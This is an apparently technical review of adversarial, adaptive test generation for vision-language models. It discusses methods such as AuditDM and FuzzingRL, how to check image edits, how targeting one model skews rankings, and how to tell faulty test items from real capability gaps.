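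Consensus among the reference models is least reliable for pictures that show something unusual, because the models may all give the typical answer, such as "two" for the number of legs on the three-legged peacock. These pictures are also among the most useful for testing whether a model bases its answer on the image.

### What the search found

To measure the benefit of training, Liu and colleagues had AuditDM turn each of 20,000 image-question pairs from the VQA v2 training set into one new pair, with PaliGemma2-3B as the target. The baseline was the same system with an untrained generator. AuditDM exposed a confirmed error in 91.1% of attempts, compared with 21.4% for the baseline. Only the baseline's prompts explicitly asked for difficult items, so the trained generator's advantage didn't come from its instructions.

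The comparison leaves out training, during which the generator saw up to 256,000 images. If the baseline had made one attempt on each of those, it would have found about 55,000 errors. If we count those errors but ignore any that AuditDM found during training, AuditDM overtakes the baseline after roughly 79,000 further attempts. A tester who needs only a few thousand failures might do better with prompting.

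The 91.1% may also be too high, because a manual check of items where the target and the references disagreed confirmed only 81.3% of them as target failures. Even so, the gap to the baseline is too wide for labelling errors to explain. Liu and colleagues don't break the success rate down by method, so it's unclear how much altering images adds to rewriting questions.

They then compared PaliGemma2-3B with the 28B model from the same family, using only new questions about original photographs so that the style of generated images couldn't favour either model. Another model, Gemma3, summarised the cause of each failure and assigned it to a category.

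| Weaker model | Skills |
|---|---|
| 3B | World knowledge, reading clocks, comparing sizes, recognising actions, understanding signs |
| 28B | Avoiding hallucination (describing things that aren't there), counting, recognising colours, understanding emotions |

The 28B model scores higher on most standard benchmarks, so the second row is useful to anyone choosing between the two. But the rates come from deliberately difficult questions, so the 28B model may not be worse at counting in ordinary use.

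Later work altered the images too. AuditDM found that small edits to objects irrelevant to the question could make the 28B model fail while the 3B model still answered correctly. This suggests that the larger model relies on different cues and isn't always more robust. AuditDM presents these cases as examples and doesn't report how often they occur, so the larger model may still be more robust on average.

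### Regenerating or editing

Liu and colleagues report that regenerated images revealed more varied weaknesses, while edits revealed more precise ones. Both results follow from how much of the picture changes. A new picture of the kitchen may have different light, a different camera angle and other objects on the table, so a search can reach scenes that no single edit would produce. But if the target then miscounts the mugs, any of those differences could be responsible. If an edit only adds a spoon, the tester can compare the target's answers before and after the edit and attribute a change in the answer to the spoon.

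Regeneration also introduces artifacts of the image model, such as unusual textures or overly tidy compositions. A target may fail because the picture looks artificial, and such a failure is weak evidence of how it handles photographs. Wang and colleagues controlled for this by passing the unaltered pictures through the same image model, asking it to reproduce them without changing the answer. Both sets of images then looked equally artificial, so style alone was less likely to explain a difference in accuracy.

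Image edits can also make coordinate answers wrong. If the task is to draw a box around an object, an edit that moves the object slightly makes the stored box wrong even though the picture looks the same. For such tasks, Liu and colleagues kept only commands that left the object in place.

Diagrams and dense text are harder to regenerate than photographs because a small error, such as one reversed arrow in a food web, can change the correct answer. When Liu and colleagues retrained a target on regenerated items, its score on AI2D, a set of school science diagrams, fell. They suspect that their image generator couldn't draw accurate diagrams.

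Editing suffers less, and retraining on edited diagrams raised the AI2D score slightly. But an editor that redraws the whole picture can still garble small print far from the requested change. Newer editors may do better. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* describes Qwen-Image-3.0 in its prompt as good at changing signs, labels and scoreboards, but this is advice to the model writing the edits, not a measurement.

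Images also take much more computation to produce than questions. With Gemma3-4B as the target, training the generator for 1,000 steps took 29 hours on 16 H100 graphics processors, and producing the images for retraining took another 63 hours on the same processors, for a total of about 1,470 processor-hours. Testing alone needs far fewer images than retraining. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* used a commercial image editor instead, at a cost of about 643 yuan for 4,396 successful edits out of 5,079 attempts, or roughly 0.15 yuan per successful edit.

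### Checking where the picture changed

An edit is sound if the intended region changed, little changed outside it, and the new reference answer is correct for the edited image. A program can measure the first two conditions.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) uses such a program to test models' explanations. The system asks a target to explain its answer, edits the visual evidence the target cites, and asks again. One target identified a racket by its strings. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the target gave the same answer and still mentioned strings. An earlier version of the method, in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025), did not check where the edit fell and risked unintended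 changes.

The newer check works as follows:

1. A language model reads the editing instruction and names the object and the type of edit.
2. A detector and a segmentation model outline the object. For an addition they use the edited picture, since the object doesn't exist in the original. Otherwise they use the original.
3. The program widens the outline slightly and lines the two pictures up, so that a small shift of the whole scene doesn't count as a change.
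4. It marks each pixel whose colour, edges or local structure differ by more than a set amount.
5. It calculates the share of marked pixels inside the outline, r_in, and outside it, r_out. The edit passes if r_in is above 10% and r_out is below 30%.

Edits that fail get one more try, which rescues about 20% of them. The system excludes the rest from scoring.

The 30% limit on changes outside the outline is loose. Suppose each mug in the kitchen fills 2% of the picture and the instruction is to turn the red one green. The editor does this and slightly redraws 3% of the remaining pixels. If it also turns the blue mug green, r_out rises only to about 5% and the edit passes. The correct answer to "How many green mugs are there?" is now two, but the tester expects one. A tester can lower the limit, or draw a separate outline around every object the question mentions and require that those stay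 the same.

The program's verdict matched one annotator's on 89.8% of 128 edits and the other's on 95.3%, while the annotators matched each other on 86.7%. The check adds something, but less than these figures suggest, because most of the edits were valid. One annotator accepted at least 100 of them and the other at least 112, so a program that accepted every edit would have matched them at least 78% and 87.5% of the time, respectively.

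### Checking that the new answer holds

Measuring pixels can't show whether the mug turned green or orange. A successful edit also doesn't always require a new answer. Ding and colleagues give the example of a target that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. If the editor removes the headlights, "car" is still correct, and only an explanation that still cites the headlights is wrong. The tester therefore has to work out the expected answer for each edit rather than count every unchanged answer as a failure.

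The easiest check is to ask a model whether the picture matches the instruction. *ReasonEdit* (2026) asks Qwen3-VL-8B whether an image matches the text used to generate it. If "no" is more probable than "yes", the system draws the picture again, up to three times, before discarding it. This question reveals the expected answer, so it is safer to show the verifier the finished picture and the test question without the intended answer. Wang and colleagues had two people do this independently, choosing from a list of options, and kept an image only if both chose the intended answer and found no fault with the image's quality.

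*DreamRealm* adds a check for edits made in sets. Each picture should make only one answer true, so people confirm that no other answer fits it. This catches edits that are correct but leave the item with two defensible answers.

### How often edits fail

*RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a project on image search, gives the most detailed breakdown of errors. It takes a wrong search result that nearly matches the query and edits it until it does match. If the result is a picture, an image editor makes three versions and the system keeps the one closest to the original. A language model edits captions. Annotators inspected 800 of the retained records, 400 of each type, and found 60 that were not clearly valid.

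| Problem | Image edits (of 400) | Text edits (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| The result doesn't fully match the query | 20 | 14 |
| The editor rebuilt the scene | 21 | 0 |
| Visible flaw in the picture | 1 | 0 |
| The original was arguably not wrong | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 42 | 18 |

About one image edit in ten was therefore doubtful, even after the system had picked the best of three. The two main problems need different checks. Measuring changes outside the intended region should catch most rebuilt scenes, but only checking the answer will catch a wrong count or a half-finished replacement. Looking for ugly pictures would have found only one of the 42 doubtful edits. Keeping the version closest to the original may contribute to unfinished edits, because it favors versions that change too little.

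Whether such a method works can depend on the quality of the image editor. With InstructPix2Pix, an editor from 2023, the retrained search model in *RePair* ranked the right picture first 43.9% of the time, slightly below the 44.2% it reached without any edited data. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it reached 46.4%. Ding and colleagues saw almost no difference between two recent editors, so the choice may matter less when both are good.

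Failure rates also depend heavily on what the edit changes. Wang and colleagues used Gemini to produce counterfactual images for five tasks and applied their blind check to every candidate.

| Task | Candidates | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 110 | 36.4% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 80 | 38.5% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 80 | 50.6% |
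| Colour of an animal | 135 | 120 | 88.9% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 120 | 90.2% |
| All | 936 | 510 | 54.5% |

The rejected images include blurred and ambiguous ones as well as plainly wrong edits, so the table measures the share of candidates that are usable, not how often the editor failed to follow instructions. The rates are much lower than the 86.6% editing success in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, but in that paper the model could choose whichever wrong option was easiest to make true.

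Wang and colleagues suggest that image generators, like the models under test, favour familiar arrangements. An image-editing model asked for a three-legged bird tends to draw the usual two legs. To get 100 usable pictures, a tester has to make about 275 for counting legs but only 111 for the shapes of signs. A closed loop makes the problem worse if it takes the reference answer from the editing instruction, because it gives higher rewards for items about counting and position, where unchecked edits fail most often.

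## How to detect and limit overfitting to one target model

Suppose two vision-language models, A and B, each answer 800 of 1,000 valid questions correctly, and both fail 100 of the same questions. A tester who keeps only the 200 questions that A fails will measure 0% accuracy for A and 50% for B, although the two are equally accurate on the full set. Questions chosen because one model fails them overstate that model's weakness relative to others. An adaptive generator makes this worse by writing more questions like the ones A failed.

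How much overfitting to one target matters depends on why the target failed. It may have failed by chance, it may have a flaw that only closely related models share, or the question may be hard for nearly every current model. Testers can distinguish these cases by measuring transfer, the degree to which items built against one target are also hard for other models.

Sheng and colleagues compared the attacked model with a separately trained copy, which gives an idea of how much the results depend on a single set of weights. On a version of the dataset with 28,522 questions, the attacked model scored 10.33% and the copy 26.64%, although the attacked model had scored 2 points higher on the ordinary questions of VQA v2. Nine models of other designs scored between 25% and 29%, about the same as the copy.

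Two things weaken this result. First, the researchers used the new dataset's validation questions to select the best version of every model except the original, which gave the others a small advantage. Second, a program that always gives the most common answer for each type of question would score 27.39%. The copy and the nine others score so close to this that we can learn little from their similar scores about how alike the models are.

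### How the choice of adversary changes a ranking

The fullest study of the problem is Phang and colleagues' 2021 work on language models. They used 18 models, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, both as adversaries and as the models being ranked. Two of their four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test natural language inference, and the other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

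They wrote no new items. Instead they removed the easy ones from each dataset with an existing algorithm called AFLite:

1. Train the adversary briefly on the task, then use it to turn every item into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using those lists as input.
3. Discard the test items that at least 75% of the classifiers label correctly.
4. Repeat until a round removes few items.

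The 18 ranked models were trained separately and in full, so none of them was used to choose its own test items. Any special disadvantage for a ranked model had to come from the pretrained base it shared with the adversary.

The items left by stronger adversaries were harder for nearly every model. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the items left by the strongest adversary, where guessing gives about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Stronger models still tended to lead on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, but the ranking became badly distorted on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues suggest that part of this is fairly harmless, because when all the models score between 35% and 45%, a handful of items can move a model several places.

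That explanation doesn't account for their other main result, that models usually fell several places in the ranking when they shared a pretrained base with the adversary. None rose, and the only ones that didn't fall were the weakest, which were already at the bottom.

The filtering also favoured items on which people disagree. Five annotators had labelled each item, and the datasets included only items where at least three chose the same label, so agreement could not fall below 60%. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI test and 73.2% on the items left by the strongest adversary. Some of those items may be hard, some ambiguous and some mislabelled, but the study could not determine how many of each there were. Plain accuracy weights them all equally, and a model is scored as wrong if it gives a label that only two of the five annotators chose.

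Phang and colleagues found similar signs in two datasets that people had written to fool a live model. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers had targeted, scored clearly below it. A model that merely lacks a skill should score near chance, so a score below chance suggests that the items were selected for that model's errors. This evidence is weaker than the filtering experiments because the 18 models included only two that writers had targeted.

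### What later work confirmed

Nobody appears to have repeated the 18-adversary experiment with vision-language models. The closest follow-up, *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026), also used language models. It studied benchmarks that use a panel of models to throw out easy questions.

Take a panel of four models and a rule that keeps a question if fewer than two of them answer it correctly. Model A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three is right. If A is then wrong, the question stays, and if A is right, it goes. Now compare A's score on this set with its score on the set that would result if an outside model had voted in its place. The second score exceeds the first by

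(e × s + l × (1 − s)) / n,

where n is the number of questions kept with A voting, e the number of those that the outsider's vote would have removed, l the number that only the outsider's vote would have kept, and s the share that A gets right on the outsider's set. Suppose n is 100, A gets 30 of those right, e is 6 and l is 4. A fails all six of the questions that would go and passes all four that would come in, so it would get 34 of 98 right, or 34.7%. Its own vote cost it 4.7 points. No term in the formula can be negative, so voting can never raise a model's score.

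Li measured the penalty on stored results. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, it was 4.07 points with a panel of eight models and 0.39 points with a panel of 96. About a third of the penalty remained when the panel voted on answers to one style of prompt and Li scored the same models on another style. Models related to the voters also scored lower, but the effect was smaller. Giving one line of models four of the eight seats instead of one lowered the scores of that line's other models by 0.66 points.

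Li then examined MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test whose builders had removed questions that most of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight were from the Llama-2 family. On the original questions that remained, 261 of 2,775 pairs of models changed order, compared with 16 to 39 in random subsets of the same size. But most of these changes involved models that scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Among models that scored at least 30% on the remaining questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than in random subsets.

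When Li added models descended from the eight, 36 reversals were too large to attribute to chance. In every one, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2. This supports Phang and colleagues' claims that much of the instability is noise near the guessing level and that the penalty for relatives of the adversary is real. More items, or easier ones, would reduce the noise but not remove the penalty. The MMLU-Pro questions were also reviewed after filtering, so the panel may not be responsible for the whole effect.

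Very small leads between models can disappear even without adversarial test items. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked for questions that favour some model families over others of equal ability. In four of five benchmarks, rebuilding the benchmark from the most neutral questions reversed close rankings more often than selecting questions at random did.

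*Vibe-Eval* (Padlewski, Bain and colleagues, 2024) provides a small but clear case for vision-language models. Its creators collected 169 ordinary questions about images and 100 hard ones, and included a hard question only if Reka Core, their own company's model, failed it. Of 13 models, Reka Core came third on the ordinary questions and eighth on the hard ones. Its exact rank on the hard set means little, because the models in fourth to eighth place were within 2 points of one another. But Reka Core went from 3.6 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus on the ordinary questions to 3.6 points behind it on the hard ones. Padlewski and colleagues warn readers that Reka Core's hard score is artificially low.

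They also noticed hard questions that the largest models failed and two small models got right, such as the colour of a hat worn by a person sitting on a giant toy bear. They suspect that large models rely too much on language. Selection could also produce some of these cases, because when questions are picked for a large model's failures, any lucky answer from a small model makes it look better than the large one.

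### FuzzingRL's transfer results

The most direct way to detect overfitting is to test the same questions on a held-out panel of models that never gave the generator feedback. Xu and colleagues did this with three models after each round of FuzzingRL's training. Failures on the target, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, kept rising, while failures on the other three peaked near round four and then levelled off or fell. The generator apparently learned weaknesses shared by many models in the early rounds and weaknesses specific to the target later. Xu and colleagues kept the generator from round four.

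This result comes from one generator trained against one target, so there is no reason to expect the same number of rounds for other generators or targets. Using the panel's results to choose the stopping point also makes the panel a less independent test of transfer. Choosing among a few checkpoints can't bias the result much, but a careful tester would measure the final transfer on models not used to make the choice.

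Xu and colleagues then gave one set of the final generator's questions to five other models and had people mark the answers. GPT-4o got 83.86% right, Gemini 1.5 Flash 78.71%, Qwen3-VL-32B 73.78%, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B 69.58% and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B 67.45%.

The paper describes comparing the trained generator's questions with those from an untrained generator and from one that had only the examples of fuzzing roles in its prompt. It states that the trained generator's questions were harder for all the models, but the published table has no scores for the other two sets. LLaVA's 67.45% could be a steep fall from 85%, or roughly what that model scores on any questions of this type. The results show that the questions are not trivial for other models, but not how far training lowered any model's accuracy except the target's.

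With the missing scores, a tester could compare how far each model's accuracy fell. The target's fell by 21 points, to 65.53%. If GPT-4o had scored 92% on the questions from before the four rounds, its accuracy would have fallen by 8 points, and about 38% of the added difficulty would have transferred to it. The existing figures do give one hint of overfitting, because the target has 32 billion parameters but scored lower than LLaVA, which has 8 billion. That is odd if the two sets of questions were comparable.

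### Skills that stay hard for several targets

Jain and colleagues trained a new generator against each of three targets, so the questions differed from target to target, and then checked whether the generators had found the same weak skills. The table gives failure rates for some of the skills, using generators of 3 billion parameters.

| Skill | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
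| Recognising signs | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Recognising logos | 56.6% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Detecting labels | 61.9% | 49.4% | 43.1% |
| Spotting fine differences | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| Judging what is next to what | 51.4% | 46.3% | 16.4% |
| Completing an image | 42.9% | 51.7% | 16.7% |

Questions about signs, logos and labels stayed hard for all three models. Qwen3-VL-8B failed 29% of all valid questions in this experiment but about half of those on signs and logos. The last three skills were much harder for the two older models than for the newer one. The 7B and 8B models would score almost the same on a test made of sign questions but very differently on one made of questions about fine differences.

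A stronger generator, with 7 billion parameters, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's failure rate on questions about user interfaces from 23.5% to 50.0%, and the skill moved from the list of model-specific weaknesses to the list of universal ones. Like the overall failure rates, the 23.5% rate partly reflected the weaker generator's limits.

Comparing results from the two generators suggests that the findings on universally hard skills are more trustworthy than the model-specific ones. The generators' lists of ten universally hard skills share five entries (signs, traffic signs, logos, labels and the way connectors fit together), but their lists of ten model-specific skills share only one. Chance is a likely reason for the smaller overlap. Jain and colleagues counted any skill with more than 20 questions, and a failure rate of 50% measured on 30 questions has a margin of error of about 18 points either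 way. Picking the ten widest gaps between targets from about a hundred skills will therefore include many that are wide by chance.

Here, "universal" also refers to skills that are weak in just three targets, all Qwen models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. These weaknesses could come from Qwen's training data, and larger models may not have them.

### A two-by-two comparison

To compare models A and B despite overfitting, a tester can run the same loop once against each model and then give both sets of questions to both models.

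| | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions built against A | 40% | 70% |
| Questions built against B | 72% | 45% |

B scores 30 points higher than A on the questions built against A, but 27 points lower on the questions built against B. Both differences are correct for their own questions, but neither is useful as a general comparison, because each model does badly on the set designed to defeat it.

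Used together, the four numbers give two estimates. Assume that being the target costs either model the same number of points. Averaging A's lead over the two sets cancels that cost:

(−30 + 27) / 2 = −1.5

So B is ahead by 1.5 points. The cost of being the target is the average amount by which the target trails the other model:

(30 + 27) / 2 = 28.5

Nearly all of the apparent difference between the models was due to the choice of target. With 200 questions in each set, B's estimated lead has a margin of error of roughly 6 or 7 points, so the tester can't conclude that either model is better.

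The assumption that being targeted lowers both models' scores equally may be wrong. If the generator happened to find more failures to exploit in A, A's score on its own set would be lower for reasons largely unrelated to its general ability. Four scores aren't enough to distinguish this from a real difference between A and B. A third set, made by a generator that saw neither model's answers, can help. If A and B tie on it as well, the near-tie above is more believable. The same caution applies to AuditDM's lists of skills on which a 28B and a 3B model are each weaker than the other.

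### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Extra cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out panel | A reply to each item from every panel model | Measures the overfitting without reducing it |
| Early stopping | Panel replies after every round, and some real failures of the target never found | The target is still at a disadvantage on the items already written |
| Several targets at once | Replies from every target throughout the search | Misses weaknesses that one model has alone, and favours models outside the group |
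| Equal search against every model compared | A full search for each model, and replies from every model to every set | Fair only to the models that had a search of their own |

A panel of other models is the easiest of these methods, and any published result should include one. Its value depends on how different its members are from the target. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one large collection of results, and more often if they shared a developer. The figure was 97% for one pair, a text-only model and a vision-language model built on a close relative of it. A tester choosing a panel should therefore check which language model each vision-language model is built on, because this may not be clear from its name or developer.

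Failures that transfer only to other models in the target's family are poor evidence of a general weakness, and those that don't transfer even that far are strong evidence of overfitting. An average can hide this difference, so it is better to report panel results model by model. If an average is necessary, a useful precedent is Bugaud, who combined the votes of models within each family before combining families so that a large family couldn't outvote the rest.

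With little extra work, the tester can also ask the target about each selected item again in slightly different words and score only the second reply. The first reply is the one that got the item selected, so scoring it would bias the result. On BigCodeBench, two thirds of Li's penalty disappeared when the scored answers were not the ones used in the voting. Li's comparison changed the prompt format and not just the wording, so the reduction could be smaller in a visual test.

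Attacking several targets at once can steer the search toward failures they share. *ArenaBencher* (2025) does this for language models, rewriting the items of an existing benchmark using feedback from a pool of models. By Li's figures, a larger pool should shrink each member's penalty. Phang and colleagues suggested combining adversaries for the same reason, but warned that it would raise the cost considerably and wouldn't prevent the selection of items that people disagree about.

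It could even make that problem worse, since every model in the pool fails an item whose reference answer is wrong. To guard against this, *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) starts from 33,262 existing items on which none of ten model families averages above 50%, then sets aside the ones that almost every model fails, leaving 16,692. That probably discards some of the best items along with the faulty ones. According to the paper, the gap between older and newer Qwen models on its final set also partly reflects the selection, because Qwen's results helped define the pool.

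Equal search is the only remedy in the table that supports a ranking, but the work it requires grows quickly with the number of models. Five models need five searches and 25 combinations of model and question set. Every search has to use the same images, generator, verifier, search budget and stopping rule. If the loop trains its generator, each search should begin from the same untrained copy.

Even then, the generator may suit one target better than another. Jain and colleagues tested a 3B and a 7B model, each as both generator and target. With either generator, the target that was the same model as the generator failed 3 points more often than the other target. These are single training runs, so the effect may be chance, but a builder can avoid this possible bias by choosing a generator unrelated to any of the models compared.

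### When a test should fit one target

A team debugging its own product doesn't need to know whether other models share a fault. Misreading the dosage on a medicine label is equally serious whether or not GPT-4o does it too. Stopping early to preserve transfer would only leave some faults unfound. Padlewski and colleagues say they built hard questions around Reka Core partly because they cared most about its failures. They also controlled which version was running, so the target couldn't change while they collected questions. A team testing someone else's model through a commercial service may not have that assurance.

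Such a team can ignore the panel and let the generator specialise. It should still keep the search varied, for the reasons given earlier, and it shouldn't publish the resulting failure rate beside another model's.

The team also needs fresh items to tell whether a repair worked. On the questions that Sheng and colleagues collected, the separately trained copy scored 16 points higher than the model under attack, without any repair. A developer who retrained the product and tested it on the old failures could mistake a gain of that size for progress. Running the search again on the repaired model, with the same budget, avoids this. So does testing a second copy retrained without the repair, if the team has the resources.

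## How to tell a real capability gap from a faulty test

Before a team spends weeks repairing a weakness that an adaptive test has found, it should check that the weakness exists. A test can record a failure even though the target read the picture correctly. Take a photograph of seven birds in a bare tree and a target that can count them:

| Source of the false failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | "How many birds are on the branch?" when two branches cross |
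| Unanswerable question | "What species are the birds?" when the picture shows only their outlines |
| Wrong reference answer | The generator missed a bird and stored "six" |
| Flawed image | An image editor had to add an eighth bird and drew something that could be a leaf |
| Strict answer matching | The target replies "seven of them" and the grading program accepts only "7" |
| Low resolution | The test program shrinks the photograph until the smallest bird looks like a twig |
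| Refusal | The target's provider blocks the picture, and the program records a wrong count |
| Chance | The target answers "seven" nine times out of ten, and the test caught the tenth |

A refusal or low resolution can also be a real limit of the product. If the target itself shrinks every picture before processing it, its users will get wrong counts too. The tester should then report that the target misses small details, not that it is unable to count.

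Public benchmarks contain many faulty items. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,250 items from 18 vision-language benchmarks and found 695 that none of 12 models answered correctly. People confirmed faults in 27.8% of those 695. The faults were wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions, and scoring programs that rejected correct replies, for instance because of rounding. After *MMGist* removed questions that were too easy or didn't need the image, 1,569 of the remaining 8,831 items (18%) were faulty. *DatBench* (2026) lists low-resolution images and wrong or ambiguous annotations among the causes of noise. Its filters discarded 42% of the driving questions in one benchmark of real-world scenes.

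### Why a search for failures collects faulty items

A generator gets the same reward for a failure whether the target or the item is at fault. Faulty items can even yield more reward, because the target fails them more reliably. A target that is weak at counting still gets some counts right, but if an image shows seven birds and the stored answer is six, a target that counts well fails every time.

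Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each carry one of 1,000 labels. People have since relabelled all 50,000 photographs in its validation set, so Guo could count how many of the classifiers' failures had wrong labels. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of the whole set, 28% of the photographs that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. By these figures, all 66 misclassified about a fifth of the wrongly labelled photographs, but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the unanimous failures were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of failure that the builder of a hard test hopes to find.

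Questions about images show the same pattern. Guo called a reference answer in VQA v2 disputed if fewer than half of the ten annotators had given it. The reference answer was disputed for 19% of the sampled questions, 44% of those that a typical vision-language model failed, and 66% of those that all six models failed. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, so these figures are closer to the annotator disagreement that Phang and colleagues found than to a count of errors. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) found a more extreme pattern for outright errors. It audited 837 items that nearly all models answered against the label, and flagged 722 as wrongly labelled and 107 as unclear, leaving eight that were neither. Among 218 randomly chosen items, the same audit found six wrong labels.

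All of these are fixed datasets, whose faulty items existed before anyone searched for failures. A closed loop can also create new faulty items. When Jain and colleagues removed the penalty for invalid questions, validity fell.

Checking questions for validity seems to prevent faulty ones from building up. Sheng and colleagues had annotators write questions to fool a model, and other annotators removed the invalid ones. Of the remaining questions, 10.5% had disputed answers, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. Guo had expected a higher rate than in VQA v2, and suggests that removing the invalid questions explains the lower one.

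### What share of the flagged failures is genuine

Let v be the share of items that are valid and e the target's error rate on valid items. The grader catches a share c of the target's real errors, wrongly fails a share m of its right answers, and flags a share k of the invalid items as failures. The share of flagged failures that are genuine is then

v e c / (v e c + v (1 − e) m + (1 − v) k).

Suppose 95% of the items are valid, and the grader catches 90% of real errors, misgrades 5% of right answers and flags 60% of invalid items. The table applies these rates to 1,000 items for a weak target and a strong one.

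| | Target errs on 40% of valid items | Target errs on 5% of valid items |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors flagged | 342 | 42.8 |
| Right answers misgraded | 28.5 | 45.1 |
| Invalid items flagged | 30 | 30 |
| All flagged failures | 400.5 | 117.9 |
| Genuine share | 85% | 36% |

The items and the grader are equally good in both columns. The number of false failures barely changes, but real failures are rare for the strong target. A loop that worked well against last year's model can therefore produce mostly false failures against this year's. The strong target also appears to fail 11.8% of the items, more than twice its true error rate.

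Improving the test raises the share of failures that are genuine, but only gradually. For the strong target, halving the misgrading rate raises this share from 36% to 45%, halving the number of invalid items raises it to 42%, and doing both raises it to 53%. If the reward instead pushes the generator towards faulty items until 20% are invalid, the share falls to 19%.

A hand count in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026) gave a share between those in the table. Qi and Wang generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions from the annotations of two photograph collections. The questions in each pair differed in one detail and had opposite answers. Qwen3-VL-8B failed at least one question in 22.2% of the pairs. One of the researchers inspected 100 failed pairs and found 45 real model errors, 37 wrong stored answers and 18 ambiguous cases. Among pairs drawn regardless of failure,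 the stored answers conflicted with the researcher's in 16.6% of those the researcher could answer, so selecting for failure roughly doubled the share of wrong stored answers.

### Why a failure seen once must be sampled again

The formula treats each error as a fixed property of the item, but a model that samples its words at random can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose 1,000 items are all valid and the grading is perfect. The target errs 5% of the time on 950 items and 90% of the time on the other 50, which test a real weakness. If the tester asks each question once, about 47 failures will come from the 950 ordinary items and 45 from the other 50. About half of the failures would then suggest weaknesses that the target doesn't have.

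The tester now asks each failed question five more times and keeps it if at least three of the new answers are wrong. This keeps nearly all of the 45 difficult items and, on average, about 0.05 ordinary ones. The check takes about 460 queries, less than half as many as the first round. Counting the original wrong answer as one of the five would bias the check, because that answer is the reason the item was selected.

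Repeating a question provides no new information if the target always picks its most probable answer. Qi and Wang scored their model this way, then changed only the instruction, from asking for a one-word answer to asking the model to rely on what is visible. The model passed 10% of the pairs it had previously failed. Its wrong answers on those pairs had typically had a probability of about 62%, so a small change was enough to produce a different answer. A tester should use the randomness setting that the product's users get, or vary the instruction slightly.

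A single success can also mislead. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 tasks three times each with the visual material removed. It passed 67 at least once but only four all three times. Many of the lucky passes were on questions with two possible answers.

Repeated sampling rules out only failures that happen by chance. If the reference answer is wrong, the target will fail the item every time, and a grader may misread the picture the same way every time. Guo showed the 66 classifiers eight new random crops of the photographs they had all failed. They still gave the original label only 0.7% of the time, but most of those labels were wrong.

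### AuditDM's manual check and its 91.1% success rate

Liu and colleagues checked by hand how many of AuditDM's failures are real. Their trained generator produced 1,000 items on which the target disagreed with the consensus of the reference models. They found that the target had really failed on 81.3% of these items. Another 11.5% were ambiguous, so the target's answer was also acceptable, and 7.2% could not be answered from the picture. With 1,000 items, the margin of error on the 81.3% is about 2.4 points.

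The check has no separate category for items that the target got right and all the reference models got wrong. AuditDM assumes such items are rare. They presumably went into the ambiguous group, which includes every case where the target's answer was accurate, so they could make up at most 11.5%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which describes a new relabelling of ImageNet, warns that using agreement among models to define a good label can entrench current models' biases.

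The 81.3% is hard to reconcile with the 91.1% search success rate reported earlier. The manual check covers only disagreements between the target and the reference models, whereas the success rate covers all 20,000 attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the target's answer differed from the label that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and people had settled on.

This difference isn't enough to reconcile the figures. Let d be the share of attempts on which the target and the reference models disagree. If 81.3% of those are real failures, and the target is also wrong on every other attempt, the success rate is

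0.813 d + (1 − d) = 1 − 0.187 d.

It can reach 91.1% only if d is below 48%. This is implausible because a generator trained to cause disagreement would have to cause it less than half the time, and the target and reference models would have to share a wrong answer on more than 90% of the remaining attempts.

A likelier explanation is that the annotation process supplied an answer even for ambiguous and unanswerable items, so some mismatches on faulty items counted as successes. Liu and colleagues don't name the target in the manual check, so the two experiments may also have used different kinds of items. If the proportions from the manual check apply to the successes, about 74% of the attempts exposed a real failure (0.911 × 0.813). That is still far above the 21.4% for the untrained generator, some of whose successes probably also came from faulty items.

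### Real failures that suggest the wrong weakness

A tester can misjudge the cause of a real failure. For example, the question about a traffic light left of a train and south-west of the stop sign "above it" breaks the atomicity rule as written. Jain and colleagues nevertheless call such questions "compositionally complex" and present them as a strength of the method.

Other cases are similar. By the paper's count, the trained generator's valid questions require 3.30 skills on average, and even the untrained generator's require 3.06.

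Suppose a question requires three skills, the target applies each correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. The target will answer 73% (0.9³) of such questions correctly and fail 27%. If the tester counts each failure against all three skills, each skill will appear to have a failure rate of 27%, although the true rate is 10%. Jain and colleagues' rates for individual skills may be too high for this reason.

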